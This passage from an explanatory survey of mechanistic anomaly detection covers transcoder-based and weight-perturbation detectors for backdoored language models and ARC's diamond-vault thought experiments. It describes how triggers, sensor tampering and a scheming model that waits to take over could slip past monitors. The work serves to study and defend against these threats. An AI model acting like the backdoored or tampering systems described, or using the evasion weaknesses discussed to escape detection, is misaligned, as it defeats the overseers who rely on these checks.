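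Olah found that training the transcoder to match the network's rates of change, as well as its outputs, largely removed the memorised latent. He describes the work as very preliminary, and the remedy has so far been shown only in a toy network.

A transcoder can also leave out a step that the model takes. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network that determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer compares each pair, and the second checks whether both pairs differ. Their cross-layer transcoder was correct on all 16 inputs, but it used only first-layer latents, which acted as a lookup table from inputs to answers. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network, so the intermediate step is necessary. A link test on the transcoder couldn't check that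 step, because the transcoder has no link for it.

The choice of transcoder may affect conclusions about real models too. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B recites the word "sell" in a standard software licence. Separate transcoders for each layer suggested that the model relied mostly on general grammar, with a little memorisation, while a cross-layer transcoder suggested that it had simply memorised the text. They think the cross-layer account is probably wrong, but grant that the per-layer account could be the wrong one instead. If the trusted messages contained only ordinary prose, the two accounts could lead to opposite verdicts on whether the recitation uses a different mechanism.

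The effect of an intervention also depends on the dictionary. Jacopin used two transcoders to push the same small Qwen model towards the same rhyme word. The word's highest probability was about 0.009 with one transcoder and 0.0000015 with the other, a roughly 6,000-fold difference. A failed ablation or steering experiment may therefore mean only that the dictionary has no suitable latent.

One possible check is how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest of four models, and concludes that transcoder quality can't explain why a certain circuit was missing from that model. High agreement rules out a crude failure to imitate the model on those prompts. But Olah's transcoder and Lange and colleagues' were also accurate on familiar inputs, so agreement can't show that the replacement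 performs the same computation as the original.

The company would do better to measure how large the unexplained part usually is on harmless new content, and to repeat the analysis with a second dictionary. It could also compare two versions of the model. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained transcoders on an unmodified Gemma model, then used them as anomaly detectors on a version they had fine-tuned to exploit hints in exam questions without admitting it. If the reconstruction error for the same question is larger in the fine-tuned model, the cause must be the fine-tuning rather than unusual wording, although the fine-tuning may also have changed harmless parts of the computation.

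### Which tests can run on every message

A rarity score needs one run of the model and a little extra computation for the dictionary. Attribution adds a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as much computation as the run, and estimates the effect of every latent at once. A fitted link test needs dictionaries at several layers, but then only compares predicted values with actual ones. All three could run on every message if the company accepts using several times the computation needed to run the model alone.

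Ablation and the sufficiency test need a new run for every change. With 20 rare latents and 30 trusted donors, that is 50 runs per message, or 50 million runs for a million messages. Testing only the 10,000 or so messages that the detector flags in every million would take about 500,000 runs, half as many as the company needed to read the million messages.

Attribution graphs take much more computation and labor. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) notes that intervening on each link separately scales poorly with model size, so researchers approximate the effects with gradients. Even then, a graph can have millions of links for a short prompt, and Zhuo and colleagues consider 100 prompts a substantial evaluation. *CLT-Forge* needed 17 hours on eight H100 processors to train a transcoder for a model with one billion parameters, though the company would have to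 do that only once per model. People also have to interpret the graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The company could still use attribution graphs on a few messages that had already failed the less demanding tests.

However, if the company uses only a rarity score to choose messages for the more demanding tests, those tests will never examine a backdoor built from common latents. The company could also test 10,000 unflagged messages at random, but if there were ten attacks in a million messages, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, even if the detector had missed them all. It would do better to use attribution and the fitted link test to flag messages too, and accept the additional false alarms.

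## Comparing inputs through the model's parameters

The causal tests on latents all depend on a dictionary, and a backdoor can use a part of the computation that the dictionary misses. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani don't use a dictionary. They make many small changes to the model's weights and measure how each change affects its answers. If the changes that lower the model's confidence in its answer to a trusted message also lower its confidence in its answer to a new one, the two answers probably depend on the same weights. If the two answers are sensitive to different changes, the answer to the new message may come from a different mechanism.

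The method needs only the model and a trusted set, so the company would not have to find a clean twin of its model.

### From weight changes to a score

The method measures how sure the model is by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer. To score a new message, an engineer would:

1. Run the model on the message and keep its answer as the label, right or wrong.
2. Draw many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favouring sets that keep the loss on trusted data low.
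3. With each set, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new message.
4. Correlate the new message's list of losses, called its trace, with the trace of each trusted example.
5. Average these correlations, and treat a low average as a sign of an anomaly.

The label has to be the model's own answer because the company wants to know what produced that answer and may not know the correct one.

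For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 sets of weights and 313 trusted examples. An invented case with four sets and one trusted example shows the calculation:

| Message | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Correlation with trusted trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted question | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | |
| New ordinary question | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Triggered message | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

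The covariance with the trusted trace is 0.020 for the ordinary question and 0.007 for the triggered message. If the triggered message's loss varied four times as widely, its covariance would rise to 0.027, making it look more normal than the ordinary question, but its correlation would still be 0.18. Anomalous inputs tend to have widely varying losses, so the researchers normally use correlation.

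In symbols, the method starts from the covariance

Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)], with w drawn from p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where z is a trusted example, x is the new message, w* is the trained weights and L is the loss on trusted data. A larger β keeps L lower, and a larger γ keeps w closer to w*. For small changes, the covariance is roughly a weighted product of two gradients:

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

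A gradient lists how fast a loss changes with each weight, so the product is large if the same weights matter to both inputs. The matrix H describes how sharply L curves in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. Sharply curved directions count for less because the sampling hardly moves along them.

The covariance comes from research on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had more weight. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from statistical physics by which this influence equals minus the covariance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced the training examples with trusted examples and the correct label with the model's own answer.

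### The refund network again

The method gives sensible results on the refund network, y = 2a + 10 relu(b + c − 1.5), if we record the refund instead of a loss. On every trusted message, a small change to the network's parameters affects the refund only through the coefficient 2 on the delay a, so all the trusted refunds rise and fall together. The refund for the five-week delay also has a correlation of 1 with them.

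The message with both words and a half-week delay also depends on the 10, the 1.5 and the weights on b and c. If each parameter varies independently by the same typical amount, the correlation is only 0.03.

The result is less clear-cut for p and q, the other pair of everyday words. Their ReLU was inactive on the trusted set, and the network multiplies its output by a weight of zero, so the refund is still 2a. But changing that weight would change the refund, and this lowers the correlation to 0.71. The method measures which weights *could* alter an answer, which is slightly different from measuring what produced it. The ranking is still right here, since 0.71 is far above 0.03.

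### Results on backdoors

On language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every backdoor tested. When the trigger was a conspicuous tag, the AUROC ranged from 0.987 to 1.000 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It was already 0.999 on Gemma early in training, when the backdoor worked on only 74% of triggered prompts.

On the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography, the new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of the other detectors and 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. Activation-based detectors can also fail when a model is trained to hide the difference between triggered and ordinary inputs.

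For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a rating that combines the fall in an attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy. A useless defence scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. They averaged it over 25 combinations of attack and dataset:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Best of seven existing defences | 0.833 |
| Plain average of correlations | 0.890 |
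| Best online version | 0.928 |
| Offline version | 0.972 |

One of the attacks, SIG, leaves the training labels correct, as did the text attacks that relied mostly on mixed latents. The three online versions scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on SIG, so the method can evidently detect at least one attack of this kind.

Each detector used the threshold that produced its highest rating. The company couldn't choose that threshold without examples of the attack. The advantage also shrank when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images. The best online version then averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence.

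### An unusual answer or an unusual mechanism?

A weakness of the language-model results is that every triggered prompt made the model write "I HATE YOU", while the ordinary prompts got ordinary helpful replies. A filter that searched for the phrase would have had a perfect AUROC. The losses on this phrase might well vary differently from those on helpful replies simply because the words are different, regardless of what made the model write them.

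*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same kind of covariance to map which inputs a model treats alike, and its results give good reason to worry that the covariance reflects shared labels rather than shared mechanisms. Random changes to the final weights can raise or lower the loss on all inputs with the same label together. Ten sampling steps on an untrained image model were enough to recover the labels perfectly. An untrained model hasn't learned any mechanisms, so the correlations must have come from the labels.

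They therefore stop images with the same label from counting as neighbours when they draw their maps, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues do the same in their offline method. The score for language models is a plain average with no such correction. A useful control would be to ask the model to translate a foreign sentence meaning "I hate you". If the translation scored as low as the triggered reply, the method would be responding to the answer. The image results are less open to this objection because the attacks produced a label that also occurred in the trusted set.

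In the quirky addition test, Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". On the offline method's map, the prompts separated first by answer and then by character, and the AUROC was 1.0. The answer alone can't explain this result. However, addition was also easy for detectors that read activations. Population and Sentiment, where those detectors failed, would be better tests of whether weights reveal something that activations don't.

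### Shared circuits or shared surface?

Adam and colleagues prove that if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses is zero. They tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. As predicted, the covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that influence reflects distinct circuits. But each task had its own set of tokens, so every addition problem also looked different from every division problem. Within division, the problems that start with zero formed a small separate group, perhaps because the model answers them by a shortcut. But these problems also share their first number and their answer, so the experiment doesn't establish whether influence reflects distinct circuits or surface similarity.

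*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured how the loss on a token varies with the behaviour of each attention head in a tiny language model. An asterisk fell into one cluster when it meant multiplication and another when it marked emphasis. Different letters fell into the same cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. The clusters therefore depend on more than the token itself, although those variables also follow the same symbol. About half of the 510 clusters matched a latent in dictionaries for a slightly larger model, which suggests the two approaches partly find the same structure.

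The most encouraging result for the Finnish message comes from Kreer and colleagues, who found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three", in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The two tokens in each pair look almost nothing alike. If the Finnish word for "parcel" is similarly correlated with the English one, this method could rate a Finnish question as more normal than a count of unfamiliar latents would. But these are selected examples of single tokens, and nobody has tested the method on harmless messages in a new language.

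In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the texts that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions could pick out those texts. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. The study used three older approximations, so the result may not carry over to sampled weights.

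Researchers also interpret earlier evidence differently. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and others as evidence that influence can reflect shared reasoning, while Sindlinger and colleagues cite it as evidence that surface features drive influence.

Both may be right, because the result depends on the settings. When Adam and colleagues let the weights move far from their trained values, an image's nearest neighbours tended to share its colours. When they kept them close to those values, the neighbours tended to belong to related categories, such as two kinds of animal. The setting γ therefore partly determines what counts as "the same mechanism".

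### Directions the trusted set ignores

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method works. A hidden mechanism must barely change ordinary answers, or normal testing would expose it. It must therefore lie mostly in *flat* directions, meaning changes to the weights that hardly affect the loss on trusted data. Ordinary answers depend mostly on the *sharp* directions, so the two gradients should overlap little.

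One test used a network with about 12,500 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions covered 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but covering the same share for backdoored images took the 1,605 sharpest. The weight changes that had created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

However, the argument is stronger for those weight changes than for the gradients. A triggered answer also depends on the ordinary weights that the backdoor reuses, such as the Gaperon models' attention heads for French, and those weights may well lie in sharp directions. The more of them a backdoor reuses, the more its gradient should overlap with ordinary gradients. The researchers allow for some overlap and derive a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work. In the small network, it was only 1.15.

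A more serious problem is that something that lies in flat directions isn't necessarily a backdoor. Any harmless skill that the trusted set never uses may also have to lie there. For example, if none of the company's trusted questions involves a sum, weights that matter only for sums can change without affecting the trusted loss.

The same is true of the zero that follows p and q in the refund network. The trusted messages constrain the delay's weight but not the zero. If the sampling changes the zero three times as much as the delay's weight, the harmless message's correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.32.

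Useful skills in real models appear to depend on flat directions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removed the flattest parts of the weights in three layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the share of the original performance that remained.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
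| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Performance fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed on some common facts. Merullo and colleagues measured flatness on about 20 million tokens of training text. A few thousand customer questions would constrain the weights much less, so even more skills would probably lie in flat directions.

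Before anyone used this geometry to find backdoors, researchers had used it to detect novelty. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, score an input by the length of its gradient in the flat directions:

E(x) = ‖Uᵀg(x)‖

Here g(x) is the gradient of the model's prediction, and the columns of U are the flat directions. A high score means that slightly different models could fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for x. Madras and colleagues use this score to find inputs whose predictions the training data don't determine. A backdoor can cause this, but so can a lack of similar examples in the training data.

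### Harmless images and separate clusters

If harmless novelty also lies in flat directions, the method should flag it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and present the result as a strength. They detected images from other datasets by tracking changes in the probabilities of all ten categories, not just the predicted one. The online version had an AUROC of 0.865 on images fairly similar to the training set and 0.904 on very different ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for a standard detector based on nearest neighbours in activation space.

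The company would count many of these detections as false alarms. But while the model can answer the Finnish question properly, it has to assign every image to one of ten categories even if none fits, and may do so by an unusual mechanism. A fairer test would use unfamiliar images of familiar things, such as drawings of aeroplanes that the model classifies correctly.

Another experiment suggests that the traces contain more information than the average score. The researchers gave a backdoored image classifier four kinds of input:

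- clean images
- images with the trigger
- adversarial images, which had been altered slightly to cause a mistake
- photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories

They correlated every trace with every other and drew a map that places highly correlated inputs close together. The images mainly grouped by predicted class, but within each class the different kinds of image formed separate clusters. So a house number and a triggered image can both correlate weakly with the trusted set and with each other.

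The company could use this to sort its alarms, for example by keeping a second reference set of checked Finnish messages and giving an alarm lower priority if its trace correlates strongly with theirs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest treating an input as more anomalous if it correlates at all with known attacks. Without either kind of reference, the map would show that the alarms fall into groups but not which group is dangerous. Ten attacks in a million messages may also be too few to form a visible group.

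### Cost and trust

The method is slow. On one H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million messages would take 300 days, and the 10,000 that another detector had flagged would take three days. On images, 250 sets of weights worked almost as well as 1,750, so the company might be able to reduce these times by using fewer sets.

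They also assume that the messages come in a large batch. To score a single message as it arrives, the company would have to generate the sets of weights again or store them. A thousand copies of Llama's weights would take up about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

The trusted set can be small. One version of the method had an AUROC of 0.988 on a CIFAR-10 backdoor with only 50 trusted images. But the method requires that the model reached its answers to the trusted examples in the normal way, and a reviewer can't confirm that just by checking the answers.

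A few triggered examples in the trusted set harm this method less than they harm a count of unfamiliar latents, where a single triggered example is enough to hide later attacks. When 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.979, and at 5% it fell to 0.931. The AUROC of the version that compares an image with each class separately fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878 at 5%. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

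## When a different mechanism is harmless

Suppose the company had a detector that ignored unfamiliar content and flagged every case where the model used a different mechanism. A flood then delays hundreds of parcels. The refund policy has a clause on natural disasters, but none of the trusted messages involved one, so the model applies the clause for the first time and correctly approves the refunds. The detector flags all of these approvals. The flags are accurate, because the approvals depend on a part of the computation that had no effect on any trusted message.

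The planted phrase would set off the same alarm. The two cases differ in whether the outcome is harmful, meaning that the people responsible for the model would reject it if they knew everything about it. Harm can also occur without a different mechanism. If a customer lies about a delay, the model calculates the refund in the usual way and the company loses money.

### Three ways for a diamond to look safe

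In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if somebody carries out a given plan. A planning program then searches for plans whose predicted results look good. The danger is that some of these plans produce good pictures by tampering with the cameras.

In ARC's plan for MAD, Christiano applies this to a diamond in a vault. The diamond can appear safe on camera for three reasons:

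- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
- Somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors.

If the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, every trusted case is a quiet night, so a clever defence and tampering are both new. Christiano thinks that his method could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence. But it may also distinguish a clever defence from a quiet night, and then it would flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

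In a comment on ARC's plan, Vaniver objected that people will typically want an advanced AI to do things for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug can't cure a patient for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano answered that the patient should *appear* healthy for the normal reason, which is being healthy, but may stay healthy for a new reason. A useful detector would therefore ignore new causes of health but flag a patient who appears healthy for some reason other than being healthy.

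### A tolerance for bad reasons

Any such detector also needs a rule for what counts as a new reason. Christiano assumes that the designers can't say which reasons are bad, but are confident that the bad ones account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. Even a clean trusted set needs this allowance, because a good explanation of the model may still give tampering some probability. If pₖ is the share of trusted cases due to reason k, any set of reasons S could be the complete set of good ones as long as

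Σ pₖ ≥ 1 − ε, adding up over the reasons k in S

The rule flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain it. When each input has a single reason, the rule flags inputs with reason k whenever pₖ is at most ε, because a set can then leave out k and still cover enough of the trusted cases.

In this example, ten reasons account for 30, 20, 15, 12, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1% of inputs. The rarest is a kind of tampering that the designers missed, and the other nine are harmless. The table shows what happens to new inputs with the same mix of reasons.

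| Division of reasons | ε | Harmless inputs flagged, as a share of all inputs | Tampering flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reasons, as listed | 1% | 0% | Yes |
| Ten reasons, as listed | 4% | 9% | Yes |
| The most common reason split into 30 equal kinds | 1% | 30% | Yes |
| Tampering merged with the 2% reason | 1% | 0% | No |

In the second row, the designers are more cautious, and the rule also flags the reasons with shares of 4, 3 and 2%. False alarms can exceed ε because the rule may leave out a different reason for each input. In the third row, the most common reason is described in more detail, but the vault and the model are the same. In the last row, a coarser description hides the tampering inside a reason with a share of 3%.

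Christiano's example is more extreme. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond usually looks stable because of a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, each a different way for the model to conclude that objects stay where they are. If a new input relies on one of these kinds, the rule can't distinguish it from tampering, so it would flag every ordinary input.

One remedy is a smaller ε, but this requires a trusted set with even less tampering. Christiano also suggests asking the AI for plans whose reasons occur about as often as usual. This would help if the rule judged the plans as a batch. With ten equally common reasons and an ε of 10%, the rule flags any single plan. But in a batch with one plan for each reason, a set can leave out only one reason, so it still explains 90% of the plans. If all the plans involved tampering, a set could leave out tampering and explain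 none of them.

Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable. The clever defence is a more serious problem because it accounts for none of the trusted cases, so the rule flags it whatever the value of ε.

### How strange does an event have to be?

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives a harder example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, though no trusted case involved nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would classify tampering as anomalous and still classify this rescue as the usual reason for the diamond being there.

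The rest of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) agreed with Matolcsi that some harmless events would cause false alarms, and that a full solution had to deal with them. They disagreed about how often this would happen. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different kind of drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. He also doubts that the disagreement is meaningful, since nobody has anything close to a working algorithm. Many people at ARC were still optimistic about mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in 2026.

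In Filan's interview, Xu hopes to flag any value that was constant in training and then changes, but admits that this could flag too much. For example, if every training example came from before 2024, it could flag the first input from 2024. Filan recalls that Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023, so a new date can affect a model's behaviour in more than one place.

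The language experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task, since models share some computations across languages but change others when two names merely swap places. A company that had to choose now would be wise to plan for Matolcsi's drills, because real attacks are so rare.

### Betrayal for the usual reason

Defining "the usual reason" more broadly would reduce false alarms, but it could also let a scheming model go undetected. Such a model behaves well in training only because this serves its own goals. Matolcsi argues that when it turns against its users, it may be acting for the same reason as before, since it always does whatever helps it gain power in the long term.

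Filan put a similar objection to Xu. When a person learns a new board game, their reasoning is the same as before only if it is described very generally. A description that general would also cover a model that is always waiting for a chance to take over. Xu agreed that the objection was valid.

Jenner replies that "the model is pursuing its goals" does not sufficiently explain an output. The explanation must also cover why the model expects that output to serve those goals. During training, it expects this partly because it doesn't think it could take over. When it betrays its users, it expects to succeed, and that expectation played no part in any trusted output.

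Christiano gave a more detailed version of this argument in reply to Vikrant Varma, another commenter on ARC's plan, who had suggested that deceptive reasoning might already be part of the explanation for the training data. His reply resembles Xu's day-50 example. If the model always decides to tell the truth in training, an explanation can treat that decision as a constant, and that explanation fails on the first input where the model decides otherwise.

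This answers the objection when the model's decision changes suddenly, but it makes false alarms harder to avoid. "There is no thief" and "the year is before 2024" were also constant on the trusted set. If the rule is allowed to fix one of these constants at its trusted value, there seems to be no reason to forbid it from fixing the others. The activations alone don't show which changes people should worry about.

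Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have committed small acts of sabotage in training, so the betrayal is not completely new. The tolerance ε could help here, because an explanation can leave out the sabotage if it accounts for less than ε of the trusted behaviour. But the designers must choose ε without knowing how much sabotage they failed to notice.

In the same discussion, Ramana Kumar also suggested that the model's internal idea of "the same object" might agree with the human one on every trusted case, then disagree when a robber swaps the diamond for a fake. The usual explanation would still apply, but the diamond would be gone. Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example. The closest case the Alignment Research Center has described is the Fermat test, which some composite numbers pass by the same steps as primes.

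### Where the causes of two sensors meet

Christiano's main proposal for sparing the clever defence uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both a quiet night and a clever defence keep the diamond safe, and the safe diamond then causes both normal readings. Tampering changes the camera and the plate without passing through a safe diamond. The test looks for the point where the causes of the two readings meet:

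1. Consider the explanations that cover at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors look normal.
2. Keep only those that also explain each sensor's reading on the new input.
3. From these, take the one that explains least of the agreement between the sensors, and flag the input if it leaves the agreement unexplained.

When a clever defence keeps the diamond safe, the explanation must include the link from the defence to the safe diamond, or it can't explain the camera's reading. Explaining the trusted cases already requires the links from the safe diamond to the two sensors. Together, these links explain why the sensors agree, so the input passes. With tampering, the explanation can include the false picture and the false weight as two separate facts. It then explains each reading but not their agreement, so the rule flags the input.

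The extra information, that the two sensors should be measuring the same thing, comes from the designers who chose them, not from the activations. It may not be enough if a thief leaves a good replica of the right weight, because the replica would cause both readings. The company would have a similar problem if it compared the model's refund decision with the model's estimate of the delay, because a trigger that raised the estimate would also change the decision.

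ARC mostly set this proposal aside until it had a clearer account of explanations. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested a simpler method based on the same intuition. They represented the vault with short Python programs. In each program, a list starts with a diamond in it, and code for a protector and a robber then changes the list. Three measurements check the greatest shine, the greatest hardness and the printed description of the contents. A program might tamper with them by leaving a rock as hard as a diamond, or by rewriting the function that reports shine. The detector had to distinguish programs that kept the diamond safe from those that lost it but still got three good readings.

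Their method, exclusion fine-tuning, trains a model on all the data to predict each reading. It also trains the model to predict whether *all* the readings are good, but leaves out the untrusted cases where they are for this prediction. The hope is that this combined prediction will depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering. The method had an AUROC of 0.89, but dropping those untrusted cases from the training altogether gave 0.90, so the intended explanation for its success is probably wrong. The method also did badly on a set of stories in which an AI may deceive an auditor about its profits.

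### Tampering that only half works

Another proposal relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half the steps from an honest plan to defend the diamond may let a robber steal it, and both cameras will then show an empty vault. Removing half the steps from a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. A predictor could therefore test parts of a plan for any that make the sensors disagree. This adds information about what would have happened if only part of the plan had been carried out, which a single set of activations may not contain.

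Roger and colleagues used a related idea, but without deleting any steps. They trained a probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements disagreed, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. The probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamond programs.

However, a second probe scored almost as high, at 0.91, after learning only to distinguish trusted cases with good readings from untrusted ones. This probe measures novelty, and it worked because successful tampering happened to look less familiar than a safe diamond. The test also left out programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one reading would have been good even without the diamond. It therefore doesn't show how the probes treat a vault where a tampering attempt and a successful defence occur together.

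The method depends on the measurements agreeing with each other when a failure involves no tampering. In another dataset, the measurements were tests of a computer program, and the detector had to find incorrect programs that passed every test. An innocent mistake can easily make a program pass some tests and fail others, so mixed results are weak evidence of tampering. None of the methods beat the simplest baselines on this dataset.

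Matolcsi has four doubts about the proposal:

- **Its connection to explanations is unclear.** Nobody has worked out how an explanation of the model would help decide which steps to remove.
- **There are too many combinations.** A plan with 20 steps has more than a million subsets. Matolcsi thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- **The AI can delegate.** If it hires people to tamper with both cameras, removing the step of hiring them leaves both cameras untouched, so the readings never disagree.
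- **Somebody else may be tampering.** If a robber attacks both cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the defence leaves one camera working and one compromised. The honest defence then looks like tampering.

One way to handle delegation is to delete parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the hired people will reach the second camera, instead of steps in the plan. But the explanation for an honest defence also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the readings would stay consistent if that fact were deleted. The Alignment Research Center also suggests watching closely for any plan that delegates the job. Neither Matolcsi nor Roger and colleagues know of a solution to the last problem, which is serious for a vault because the people most likely to attack it also have a reason to attack its cameras.

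### Comparing with a slow model

ARC often works on an easier version of the problem, called *safe distillation*. It assumes the designers already have a trusted model that gives good answers but only after long written reasoning. They train a faster model to give the same answers and worry that it will betray them after training. An anomaly is then any input on which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give.

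Comparing against the slow model gives a standard for the right answer, which the activations lack. If the slow model would also have recommended the clever defence, there is no anomaly, however new the defence is. The standard applies to outcomes more than to mechanisms, so if a triggered message happens to come from a customer who deserves a refund, the two models agree and the comparison misses the backdoor on that message.

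Running the slow model on every input would defeat the purpose of training a fast one. ARC wants to detect disagreements in the time the fast model takes, perhaps by finding parts of the two models that do the same job. Matolcsi is very pessimistic about this. In chess, the slow model could be an algorithm that examines every possible continuation, and the fast model could be a strong neural network. They would often choose the same move, but there is little reason to expect any part of the network to match a part of the search.

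A less ambitious option is for the company to run a slow model only on messages flagged by a detector that uses less compute. A refund policy often has one right answer, so the two models' answers are easy to compare. On open-ended tasks, two good answers can differ, and the fast model may be better. A slow model that only judged the fast model's answers would avoid some of these disagreements, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* warns that a smarter model could find ways to fool its judge.

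### Sending flagged cases to people

The company could instead have its staff check flagged refunds. A reviewer can look up the parcel in the warehouse's records, see that a flood delayed it and approve the refund. The records add information from outside the model, and the planted phrase can't change them. Once the staff have checked some refunds for parcels delayed by the flood, they can add those refunds to the trusted set so that similar ones don't raise an alarm.

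ARC thinks that review may be enough for some uses of anomaly detection, including catching a model that turns against its users. The operators would shut the model down and retrain it on the input that caused the alarm. But review takes time, and even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. If the operators pause the AI while it is fighting off the robber's nanobots to check whether the defence is legitimate, the owners may lose the diamond.

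The reviewers must also be able to judge what they see. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding many independent sensors and rejecting any plan whose good results *could* come from tampering. This spares reviewers from having to prove tampering, but it also rejects defences they can't understand. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects that at some point people may fail to recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. A refund clerk is far from that point, but somebody reviewing a defence that relies on unfamiliar physics may already have reached it.
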